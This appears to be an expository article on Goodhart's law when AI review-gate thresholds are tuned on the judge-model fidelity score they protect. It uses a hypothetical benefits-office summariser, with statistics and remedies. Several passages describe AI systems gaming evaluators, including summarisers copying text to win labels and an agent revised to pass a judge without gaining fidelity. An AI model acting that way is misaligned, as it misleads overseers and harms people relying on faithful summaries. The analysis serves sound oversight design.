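# Goodhart's law when governance settings are tuned on the fidelity score they protect

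## What it means to tune a safeguard on its own score

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it to control the thing it measures. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to school tests, hospital targets and machine learning. It is also relevant to the safeguards that organisations put around AI systems. Many of these safeguards have adjustable values, such as the score below which a review gate stops an output, the share of outputs that auditors check, or the weight of a penalty. Each such value is a *governance setting* (or governance parameter). An obvious way to choose one is to try several values and keep the one that gives the best score for whatever the safeguard exists to protect. Any trouble starts when the organisation also presents that score as evidence that the safeguard works.

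### A gate with nine possible thresholds

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent, a language model that works through multi-step tasks on its own, to condense case files into one-page summaries. Caseworkers later decide appeals from the summaries, mostly without opening the files, so the office needs summaries with high *fidelity*. Fidelity is how faithfully a system's output or conduct keeps to what it should preserve. Here that is the content of the file, but for other safeguards it could be an instruction, a principle, or the intent of the person the system acts for. A summary has low fidelity if it leaves out a missed deadline or reports that a claimant admitted something she denied, even if it reads well.

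The office can't reread every file to check its summary, since that would defeat the purpose of having summaries. Instead, a second language model, the judge model, processes each file together with its summary and returns a *fidelity score* from 0 to 100. This score is only a proxy for fidelity, and a proxy can differ from what it stands for more than people expect. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a case in which researchers looked for the entries in medical records that best predict a stroke, and found accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies among the strongest predictors. The records contained the billing codes of people who had gone to a doctor and received tests and a diagnosis, rather than a direct record of who had a stroke, so the model had largely learned to pick out people who use a lot of health care.

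The gate releases a draft as the agent wrote it if the draft scores at or above the threshold. If the draft scores below the threshold, a human rewrites it before release. The judge model scores the rewrites too, so every released summary has a score.

To choose the threshold, the office takes 500 past case files, has the agent summarise each one, and has staff rewrite all 500 drafts. The judge model scores all 1,000 texts. For each of nine thresholds, from 50 to 90 in steps of five, the office then calculates which 500 texts would have been released and their mean score. The strictest threshold may not give the highest mean, because it replaces many good drafts, and a human rewrite of a draft that scored 88 can easily score 84. Suppose a threshold of 80 gives the highest mean, 87. The office sets the gate to 80 and tells its oversight board that the safeguard works because released summaries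 average 87 for fidelity.

The 87 may mislead the board even though nobody has cheated. The threshold of 80 may have beaten the others partly because of which 500 files the office happened to pick. *Selection inflation* is the part of the winning setting's score that comes from this kind of luck and disappears on fresh cases. The judge model may also miss certain omissions that an experienced caseworker would catch. The *proxy gap* is the difference between score and fidelity that remains however many fresh cases the office scores. Finally, the system may change after the gate goes live. If engineers revise the agent's instructions until more drafts clear the gate, and those drafts turn out to be the ones that quote the file at length, a score of 85 no longer means what it meant before. *Adaptation* is a change in the governed system that people or training make because of the score, and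 that alters how the score relates to fidelity.

How much this matters presumably depends on *search pressure*, meaning how many settings the office tries and how much earlier scores guide each trial. Trying nine thresholds in a single pass is light pressure. The pressure would be heavy if the office also varied the audit rate and the wording of the judge model's instructions, and ran several hundred trials, using each result to choose the next trial.

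### Three jobs for one number

The fidelity score does three jobs in this office, and they place different demands on it.

In daily use, the gate compares each draft's score with 80 and releases the draft or holds it back. A constant error is harmless here because the threshold can be moved to offset it. If the judge model overrated every draft by ten points, a threshold of 90 would sort the drafts exactly as 80 would with an accurate judge. The scores only need to rank the drafts correctly, at least near the threshold.

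The office chooses the setting by comparing mean scores across thresholds, so the differences between those means have to be right. An equal error on every text again cancels out, but an unequal one does not. Suppose the judge model scores the agent's prose ten points too high and scores human prose correctly. Rewriting then looks less worthwhile than it is, so the office sets the threshold too low and sends out drafts that a human would have improved.

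Certifying the result is more demanding. The board takes 87 as the actual level of fidelity, so even a constant error matters: if the score runs ten points high, a true 77 is reported as 87. The board also needs some assurance that a bad safeguard would have scored low. But the office kept the setting of 80 because it had the highest mean of the nine, and choosing that way favours a high number whether or not the safeguard works.

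The office has no technical need to use one score for all of this. It could run the gate on the judge model's score, choose the threshold from caseworkers' ratings of a small sample, and certify the result with some other measure. The judge model's score is attractive because it already exists for every text, so reusing it requires no further scoring.

The operating job closely matches a model in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In the model, a regulator has a goal G but cannot observe it directly, so the regulator uses a proxy M and permits only states of the system where M is at least some threshold c. The gate fits this model if G is fidelity, M is the fidelity score and c is 80. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse, and they sort these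 effects into four kinds. Their model does not specify how the regulator chooses c. In the benefits office, the gate uses the fidelity score to select among drafts, and the office uses the same score to select among gates. Applying their analysis to this second selection is an extension they did not make.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. According to *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account by the economist Charles Goodhart, each country chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways to count the money in an economy) that had shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank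 of England, commented on this at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1990), saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He meant it as a throwaway line, based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

The central banks' procedure closely resembles the benefits office's. They compared several candidates on past data, chose the one with the best record, and then relied on it. Some disappointment was likely even if nobody's behaviour had changed, because the best record out of several usually owes something to luck. Goodhart's account does not separate this from the effect of control, and explains the failure by changes in behaviour. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, illustrates his explanation with wedding rings. Ring sales may well predict births a year or so later,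 and the correlation is not spurious, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings and have children anyway. The correlation held under the customs and policies of its time, which did not include the restriction. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point and offered a partial remedy. Forecasts can survive a change of policy if the model behind them already includes how people will react to it.

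Goodhart also observed, in a less often quoted remark that fits the certifying job well, that authorities who have set a target often have an incentive to show that they have met it. They may change their own conduct to do so, or ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome. In the benefits office, the same team picks the threshold and reports the 87.

The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who adapted a line by Hoskin. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), in *Audit in the British University system*, changed this to "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about the spread of performance evaluation through universities, and one of her examples was the upper-second-class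 degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more it becomes the expected result. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but much broader, because it omits the statistical regularity and the control. It also leaves "target" undefined, so we can't tell from it whether a score that someone consults nine times to pick a threshold has become a target in her sense.

Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes. It holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it is subject to "corruption pressures" and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Campbell's clearest illustration was a schooling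 experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on an achievement test and taught the pupils answers to test items. The scores lost their meaning and the teaching got worse, and the second effect is the more worrying one for a safeguard.

Thomas and Uminsky describe a case from England's health service in the 2000s, when officials used one number both to steer hospitals and to certify their performance. Hospitals had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, made patients wait in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. According to the official figures, 90% of patients saw someone within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had. Gaming may not explain the whole gap, since patients can misremember how long they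 waited, but nobody could have detected any gap from the official figure alone. The survey served roughly as a *reserved metric*, a differently built measure of the same thing that no one consults while choosing the setting. For the benefits office, a caseworker might produce a reserved metric by listing the facts in a file that bear on the appeal and counting how many the summary gets right.

### Training, tuning and validation data

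Developers build a model such as the agent by *training* it. Thomas and Uminsky quote a standard textbook definition of training as finding parameters that significantly reduce a cost function, which typically includes a performance measure computed over the whole training set. In training, a measure is the target by definition, and developers search over an enormous number of internal values. Tuning a governance setting is a much smaller search, in which the office changes one number on a gate outside the agent and leaves the agent's internal values alone. People disagree about whether that difference in scale makes tuning safe.

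*Tuning data* are the cases whose scores are used to choose the setting, in this example the 500 past files. *Validation data* are cases kept out of that choice and used only to check it. The office in the example has none. It could have drawn 1,000 files, chosen the threshold on a random half and reported the mean from the other half.

Two professions use the word "validation" in nearly opposite ways. In much machine-learning writing, the "validation set" is the data developers use to compare settings and pick the best, and the "test set" is the data they hold back for the final check. In model-risk practice, which banks developed to guard against losses from faulty models, validation is an independent check, normally by people who did not build the model. So when an engineer truthfully writes that a threshold performed best on the validation set, a risk officer can take this to mean that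 someone independent has approved it. From here on, the words have the meanings in this table, even where a source uses them differently.

| Term | What people do with the data | Usual name in machine learning | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Fit the internal parameters of a model | Training set | The texts from which developers built the agent and the judge model |
| Tuning data | Compare settings and pick one | Validation set, or development set | The 500 past files |
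| Validation data | Check the chosen setting, and nothing else | Test set | Files put aside before the search, if there were any |

A file counts as validation data only if its score has not been used to choose a setting. If the office scores the reserved half, dislikes the result and goes back to try a threshold of 82, the reserved half has become tuning data, even if the folder is still labeled "validation". Scoring fresh files with the same judge model can reveal selection inflation, since the luck of the first 500 files does not carry over. The office needs a reserved metric to reveal the proxy gap, because a judge that overlooks a kind of omission in the old files will overlook it in the new ones.

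### May a score that guards a system also steer it?

This question appears to have no established literature under its own name. Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell wrote about central banks, universities and social programmes, and the arguments about gates and thresholds come mostly from related work on statistics, AI alignment and the oversight of AI agents. There are three possible answers.

One answer is that a metric that guards a system must never be used for tuning, because its value as evidence depends on nobody having searched for settings that raise it. Another is that tuning is acceptable if the office compares a modest number of settings on tuning data and reports the score from untouched validation data, because the inflation then stays small and the board can see how large it is. The remaining answer is that flaws in the judge model matter more than tuning, because a judge that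 overlooks part of what makes a summary faithful will give misleading scores with or without tuning, and testing on fresh files will only repeat the error.

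## Three ways the score and fidelity come apart

Selection inflation, a proxy gap and adaptation can each make the benefits office's score of 87 overstate actual fidelity. Some arithmetic shows how large each effect can be, and why scoring fresh files with the same judge model reliably reveals only selection inflation.

### Luck in the winning setting

Suppose the office widens its search to 20 configurations, each combining a threshold with an audit rate. To keep the sums simple, it replaces the mean score with a pass rate, the share of released summaries in which the judge model finds no error. Suppose also that the configurations are equally good, each with a long-run pass rate of 0.80. The office doesn't know this and tests each configuration on a separate batch of 200 files.

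Suppose 20 configurations each have a true pass rate of 0.80, and each is scored on a separate batch of 200 files. The standard error of each score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or about 0.028. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning configuration will score about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.028 ≈ 0.85 on average. On fresh files it will average 0.80. Anyone who sees the pass rate fall after launch may wrongly conclude that the gate has got worse.

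For k configurations whose scores have normal errors with standard error σ, the expected inflation is at most σ√(2 ln k). For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is at most the sum of exp(t × error) over all k errors, and that sum averages k·exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. This limit is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k).

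With 20 configurations the bound is 0.069, somewhat above the actual inflation of 0.053. The bound is a poor estimate for short lists. For four candidates it gives 1.67 standard errors when the true value is 1.03, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the list's length, inflation grows slowly as the list gets longer. With a thousand equally good configurations, the winner would score about 0.89. Quadrupling the number of files halves the inflation. These results assume that the office fixes its list beforehand, since inflation can build up much faster when earlier scores guide later trials.

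Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better. With 16 tuning cases, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out cases. With 256 tuning cases, it was 1 to 5 points higher. The gap should also shrink with more cases when a gate is tuned, but these figures don't carry over directly because Hu and Tang tuned instructions rather than thresholds and reused the same cases every round.

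Identical candidates can receive different scores by chance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. Researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. That difference is within the margins of error of about 20 points, but a developer who could submit both copies and publish only the better score would still have gained those places.

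Most offices would run all 20 configurations on the same 200 files rather than give each its own batch, and this shrinks the inflation. If the batch happens to contain easy files, all 20 pass rates rise together, which doesn't help any configuration overtake the others. Thresholds of 75 and 80 treat a file differently only if its draft scored between the two, so their pass rates mostly rise and fall together. Two configurations with pass rates of 0.80 and unrelated results would disagree on 32% of files. If they disagree on only 8%, the variance of the difference between their measured pass rates falls to a quarter, and the winner's pass rate appears to be 0.83 rather than 0.85.

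Mania, Miller and colleagues proved in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that this kind of similarity tightens the bound. They also measured how similar 66 models were on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Neighbouring thresholds on one gate are probably even more similar, though nobody appears to have measured this.

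Inflation is also greatest when all configurations have the same true pass rate. If the true rates instead vary with a standard deviation of 0.028, the same as the sampling error, half of the winner's apparent lead is real. With separate batches, the winner averages about 0.875 on the tuning data and 0.837 on fresh files, so the inflation is smaller and the office has also found a better gate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, finding that the bias builds up while candidates are close and becomes negligible once a leader has emerged.

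*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two ways to define the overstatement, as the gap between the winner's score and the winner's own true level, or as the gap between that score and the true level of the truly best option. Selection inflation is the first gap, and the board needs that one because it relies on the gate the office actually chose.

### Errors that clear the gate

The inflation above would have occurred even with a perfectly accurate judge model. Now suppose the office has unlimited files, so luck no longer matters, but the judge model makes mistakes. A draft's score is S = F + E, where F is its fidelity and E is the judge model's error on that draft. Suppose F and E are independent and normal, on a scale where each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge model is then unbiased over all drafts. The gate releases the drafts with S above 1, about 24% of the total.

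The released drafts have a mean score of 1.83 and a mean fidelity of 0.92. S has a standard deviation of √2, so the threshold is 0.707 standard deviations above the mean. The mean of S above that point is √2 × 0.3107 / 0.2398 = 1.83, where 0.3107 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.707 and 0.2398 is the area to the right of it. F and E contribute equally to S, so half of the 1.83 is fidelity and half is error. The gate releases some drafts because they are faithful and others because the judge model overrated them. Although the judge is unbiased, the released drafts have a proxy gap of 0.92, purely because the gate selects on the judge's scores.

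Testing on new drafts doesn't reveal this gap. If the office gates a thousand new drafts and averages the scores of those it releases, it gets about 1.83 again, which the board would probably regard as a successful replication. The average repeats because the new drafts have gone through the same selection on the same kind of error.

Rescoring the same released drafts can reveal part of the gap. Judge models often give somewhat different scores to the same text on different runs, and this part of E averages out on a second scoring. If E were entirely such noise, the second scores would average 0.92 and reveal the whole gap. But rescoring does not reveal errors that the judge model repeats, such as failing to detect missing deadlines.

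*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related point about using the same predictive model to choose a decision and then forecast how well it will turn out. In the case it constructs, the model's average error shrinks to zero as data accumulate, yet the forecast for the chosen decision stays too optimistic. Splitting the data and re-estimating on a separate part reproduces the optimism. The proof concerns one constructed setting, but it shows that an accurate and stable estimator does not guarantee a realistic forecast.

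Real judge models also make systematic errors. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic measures of whether a summary agrees with its source. The most robust was GPT-4o-mini, a general language model prompted to give a score, but its scores were influenced by what it had learned in training. When the source document contradicted that knowledge, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was true. Such errors are still rare, but in a benefits office they would presumably fall mostly on claimants with unusual circumstances, and a fresh sample of files would contain the same proportion of them.

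### A summariser revised to pass

Both calculations assumed that the agent doesn't change. Suppose engineers revise it because human rewriters can't keep up with the drafts that the gate holds back. The new drafts are exactly as faithful as the old ones, but the judge model scores each of them one unit higher, so S = F + E + 1. The threshold is still 1.

Half of the drafts now pass the gate, up from 24%. The mean score of released drafts rises from 1.83 to 2.13, while their mean fidelity falls from 0.92 to 0.56. The engineers have left the threshold unchanged, but the effect is the same as lowering it by one unit.

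A genuine improvement would have produced the same scores. If the revision had raised every draft's fidelity by one unit and left the judge model's errors unchanged, half of the drafts would again have cleared the gate, with a mean score of 2.13. The mean fidelity of those drafts would have been 1.56. The office can't use the scores to tell this revision from the actual one, however many drafts it collects.

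A model can easily raise its score by copying. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes summarisers trained on the preferences of human labellers, who were told to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but were not told to penalise copying. The trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on a dataset called TL;DR and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying made it easy for the models to be accurate, but because of the gap in the instructions, they produced a different kind of summary from the one the developers wanted.

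Copied text can also mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 systems had built entirely from extracts of news articles. The checks found at least one faithfulness problem in 30.3% of them. One summary of an article about Mount Everest joined "More than 200 climbers have died" to "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to reach the summit. More often, a summary included a pronoun without the noun it referred to (15.4% of summaries), or a sentence beginning with a word like "but" without the text that came before it (10.7%). Only one of five automatic measures had more than a small correlation with the human labels. In a case file, a copied "She admitted this" could follow the wrong sentence and turn an admission about a late form into an admission of fraud.

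Ramprasad and Wallace used a cruder trick, appending sentences with no content to summaries. This raised the scores of most measures, and it often raised several of them more than using a more factual summariser would have. GPT-4o-mini's scores barely changed. The scores from the office's judge model might also be unaffected by this trick, but that wouldn't show whether copying would affect them.

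According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a system under enough optimisation pressure tends to satisfy the evaluation signal instead of the real objective if it can learn the signal and if satisfying it takes less work than meeting the objective. Long quotation fits this description well because it is easier than deciding which facts in a file bear on an appeal. The claim generalises from one project's experiments, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb than as a law.

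### The four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of Goodhart effect fit these failures, though not one to one. *Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise. Both numerical examples are regressional, because choosing the best of 20 configurations favors one whose batch happened to raise its score, and gating drafts favors those that were scored too high. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable with any inexact metric. Scoring more files reduces the noise from the batch but not a judge model's consistent errors.

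*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the familiar relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. An office that has compared its judge model with caseworkers only on drafts scoring 60 to 85 knows little about drafts scoring above 95, some of which may score that high by reproducing whole pages. This proxy gap widens as the threshold rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of rational agents, notes that the breakdown may not appear at all under weak optimisation. Nine thresholds tried without incident would then be little evidence of how a much stricter gate would perform.

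In *causal* Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between the score and fidelity. In the simplest case, the regulator changes the metric but not the goal, as the engineers did when they gained one unit of score without any fidelity. In a subtler case, the score and fidelity share a cause. Suppose clear writing tends to go with both fewer mistakes and higher scores. Once the engineers have made every draft equally clear, clarity no longer accounts for any difference between drafts, so the score ranks them less accurately than before, even though the drafts may be better overall.

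*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different goals. If the office pays an outside vendor for each released summary, and the vendor revises the agent, the same extra unit of score has an adversarial cause. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. It can happen without malice if the other party's incentive matches the regulator's metric better than the regulator's goal.

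Selection inflation is therefore always regressional. A proxy gap can be regressional or extremal, and adaptation can be causal or adversarial. Moving a threshold isn't adaptation in itself, because it only changes which existing drafts the office releases.

### When a stricter gate helps, stalls or does harm

In the example with normal errors, an office that has to use an imperfect judge model should still raise the threshold. Raising it from 1 to 2 and then 3 increases the mean fidelity of released drafts from 0.92 to 1.32 and then 1.75. The proxy gap grows by the same amounts, so the reported score becomes more misleading while the summaries get better.

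This favorable result depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, or how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. Normally distributed errors have a light tail, so very large ones almost never occur. Errors that follow a power law have a heavy tail, so a few are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes what happens to a goal when someone keeps only the options that score highest on a measure equal to the goal plus an error. The paper doesn't discuss review gates, but a gate that releases everything above a threshold selects in the same way.

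For a normal goal with independent normal error, they found that the correlation between measure and goal among the survivors fades to zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even as the measure gets worse at ranking what remains. They also dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent. If the two are jointly normal, the mean fidelity above a high threshold m approaches

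m × (Var F + Cov) / (Var F + Var E + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance between fidelity and error. In the running example this is m/2.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's result requires fidelity to vary more than the error does. If fidelity has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −m/4. A stricter gate then releases less faithful drafts, even without a heavy tail. This could happen if a judge model overrates the worst summaries most, perhaps because invented details make them read smoothly. But the score would then be negatively correlated with fidelity over all drafts, so even a small comparison with caseworkers' ratings should reveal the problem.

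A stricter gate can also fail to raise fidelity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case where fidelity is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. This distribution is memoryless, so when a draft's error is large enough to reach the bar, the expected excess is the same however much error the draft needed. Once the bar is above 1, every draft needs some error to clear it, and raising the bar further leaves the mix of good and bad released drafts unchanged. If the errors vary as much as fidelity does, mean fidelity stays at about 0.74, compared with 0.5 for all drafts. They call this a *weak* Goodhart's law.

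With a power-law error, making the gate stricter eventually lowers the mean fidelity of the drafts it releases. Suppose fidelity is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are at least 0.05, and the density of errors falls with the 3.5th power of their size. Over all drafts, the score has a correlation of 0.97 with fidelity. If the gate releases the top 5% of drafts, their mean fidelity is 0.94. If it releases one draft in 1,200, the mean is 0.72, and at one in 17,000 it is 0.58. Nearly all the drafts that pass such strict gates do so because of a huge error, and huge errors are as common among bad drafts as among good ones.

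*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general form of this for thresholds. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true value of whatever passes returns to the mean of the unselected population as the threshold rises. If the independent error instead has a very light tail, and the true value has no upper limit, that mean rises without limit. So as long as errors are independent of fidelity, a gate that is too strict can lose its benefit but ends up no worse than no gate.

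A gate can do worse than no gate only if the score's errors depend on fidelity. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the judge's errors have the same variance and average zero at every level of the goal, but have the heaviest tails where the goal is lowest. Selecting hard enough on the measure then drives the goal down without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a similar example in which the expected goal falls to its minimum. For the office, this would mean that the least faithful summaries also receive the most erratic scores, so a disproportionate share of the very highest scores go to them. These constructions prove that such an outcome is possible, but they don't show how common it is.

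The word *strong* has two meanings here. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong when the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the survivors, as happens with an independent power-law error. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the word only when the goal is driven to its minimum, so by their definitions the same case is weak.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to an actual gate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes that the proofs cover particular families of distributions. Reward models rate outputs during training, and developers can optimise for those ratings so hard that real quality falls. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also thought the independence assumption was probably false in practice, and they didn't study judge models that score summaries.

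The office's score can't exceed 100, which rules out a heavy tail in the strict sense, but a cluster of badly overrated drafts at 98 to 100 would do similar damage if the gate were set at 98. Ordinary gates are more reassuring because they aren't very selective. In the power-law example, fidelity was still near its peak when the gate released one draft in 20, and few offices could afford to have humans rewrite the other 19.

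Tails matter even less when the office chooses between configurations. A pass rate on 200 files averages 200 verdicts, and the sampling error of such an average is close to normal however the individual verdicts are distributed. If luck is the only source of error, picking the best of 20 configurations inflates the winner's score, but the winner is still on average at least as good as a configuration picked at random. Averaging does not remove the error if the judge model systematically scores one configuration too high, as it would if it overrated the agent's prose.

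### Matching remedies to failures

Selection inflation is the easiest to correct. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 cases that were not used in selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is sampling error, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred cases. An office with no spare cases can instead correct the winning instruction's score statistically. The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes a smaller adjustment when few other candidates score close to the winner.

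Reducing the proxy gap takes information that the score doesn't contain. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collected trusted labels for a small share of cases, used them to learn how judge scores relate to the labels, and applied that relationship to the rest. In a test on 4,961 prompts and five versions of a system, with labels on 5% of cases, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly. Its confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals built on raw judge scores never did. In the example with normal errors, calibrating the scores this way means halving them, which turns the misleading 1.83 into the correct 0.92.

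Calibration goes out of date when the agent changes. Halving the revised agent's score of 2.13 gives 1.06, but its true mean fidelity is 0.56. Landesberg and Narayan test each new version on a small set of fresh labels to see whether the old relationship between score and fidelity still holds, and this test caught a version designed to be adversarial. The office would need caseworkers to label some summaries after every revision of the agent, and this would help only if their labels were better than the judge model's scores.

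Using several judges is cheaper. With the threshold still at 1, averaging the scores of two judge models with unrelated errors would cut the proxy gap from 0.92 to 0.56 and raise the mean fidelity of released drafts to 1.13. The second model doesn't help catch omissions that both models overlook. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combine several weak measures of factual consistency and discard cases on which the measures strongly disagree. But they use the result to train summarisers, and a summariser can in time adapt to a combination of measures, just as it can to a single one.

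*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends basing the final decision on fixed, rule-based checks, because a system can't persuade them. The office could have a program confirm that every date and amount in a summary also appears in the file. That would catch invented figures, but not a correct date attached to the wrong event. A reserved metric, such as the caseworker's fact count, covers more but takes more work per file.

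| Remedy | Selection inflation | Proxy gap | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tuning cases, with every setting scored on the same ones | Shrinks it | No effect | No effect |
| Validation data scored by the same judge model | Removes it on average | Reproduces it | Can't tell a gamed improvement from a real one |
| Statistical correction of the winner's score | Removes most of it if the noise estimate is sound | No effect | No effect |
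| Several judge models combined | Shrinks it slightly if their noise is unrelated | Shrinks it, except for shared blind spots | Makes gaming harder for a while |
| Trusted labels used to calibrate the score | Removes it only if the calibrated score comes from fresh cases | Removes it on average, if the labels are sound | Works only with new labels after each revision |
| Fixed rule-based checks | No effect | Closes it only for what the rules cover | Blocks gaming only on those points |
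| Reserved metric on fresh cases | Removes it on average | Reveals it, unless both measures share a flaw | Reveals it if the office repeats the check after each revision |

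## The view that a guarding metric must stay out of tuning

People who want to keep guarding metrics out of tuning start from the fact that a high score is evidence for a gate only if a bad gate would probably have scored low. Suppose the oversight board has a reserved metric, such as the caseworker's fact count, and 90% of sound gates and 10% of unsound ones reach its pass mark. If the board thinks a new gate is as likely to be sound as unsound, a pass should raise its confidence that the gate is sound from 50% to 90%.

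Now suppose the office tests up to nine designs on this metric and stops at the first pass. An office that can't build a sound gate still has a 61% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9⁹), and an office that builds only sound gates is almost certain to get one. If the board thinks the two kinds of office are equally likely, a pass now raises its confidence that the gate is sound from 50% to only 62%. The metric is as accurate as before, but a pass is weaker evidence because the office had up to nine chances to get one.

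This calculation assumes that the nine attempts pass or fail independently. Nine thresholds on one gate would tend to pass or fail together, so the real loss of evidence would be smaller.

### What a held-out score gives away

People who check a setting on validation data often dislike the result, change something and check again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Reusable Holdout* that the usual methods of statistical inference assume analysts fix their procedure before they look at the data. Analysts more often choose the next analysis based on the last one, which makes the process *adaptive*.

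*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces its subject with a cartoon about jelly beans. Someone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will eventually find one that passes the conventional significance test. With 20 colours and a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false link is 64%. This is the easy case, because a statistician who knows that 20 colours were tested can correct for the number of tests.

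The same goes for an office that writes down its list of settings before scoring any. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one pass rate measured on n files is wrong by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2nτ²). For k settings, the chance that any of the measured rates is that wrong is at most k times this bound. The number of settings the office can score at a given accuracy and confidence therefore grows exponentially with the number of files. With 500 validation files, it can score about 550 settings and still be 95% sure that every result is within ten percentage points of the truth. With 1,000 files, it can score about 12 million.

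Adaptive choice uses up the files much faster. If the office learns after each trial only whether the validation score went up or down, and picks the next setting accordingly, then q trials have 2^q possible sequences of results. Each sequence could lead to a different final gate, so the office has in effect chosen from up to 2^q gates, although it has scored only q. With k = 2^q, the limit on expected inflation for a list of k settings, σ√(2 ln k), becomes about σ√(1.39q). After 100 trials the limit is 11.8 standard errors, compared with 3.0 for a fixed list of 100. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by the same group as *The Reusable Holdout*, also derives guarantees from description length, which is roughly the number of bits needed to write the result down.

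An office can get close to these upper limits by accident. Suppose the judge model passes exactly one version of each file's summary, the draft or the rewrite, and nobody can predict which. Any rule for picking a version then has a true pass rate of 50%. Staff make up arbitrary rules, such as releasing the draft if the case number is even, and test each rule on the same 500 validation files. They keep the rules that score above 50%, reverse the ones that score below, and let all the rules vote on each file. A single kept rule picks the passing version for about 51.8% of those 500 files, which looks harmless, but voting combines the small gains from many rules into a larger gain on the same files.

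| Arbitrary rules tested on the 500 files | Average score of the best single rule | Average score of the combined vote | True pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 54% | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 56% | 64% | 50% |
| 500 | 57% | 79% | 50% |

The combined vote scores 79% whenever there are as many rules as files, so an office that doubles its files can test only about twice as many rules for the same error. This agrees with *The Generic Holdout*, which reports that the number of queries a dataset can support grows exponentially with its size if analysts fix the queries beforehand, but only linearly if they naively choose queries based on earlier answers. A *query* can be any question whose answer is an average over the cases, such as the pass rate at a given threshold.

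### How Thresholdout works

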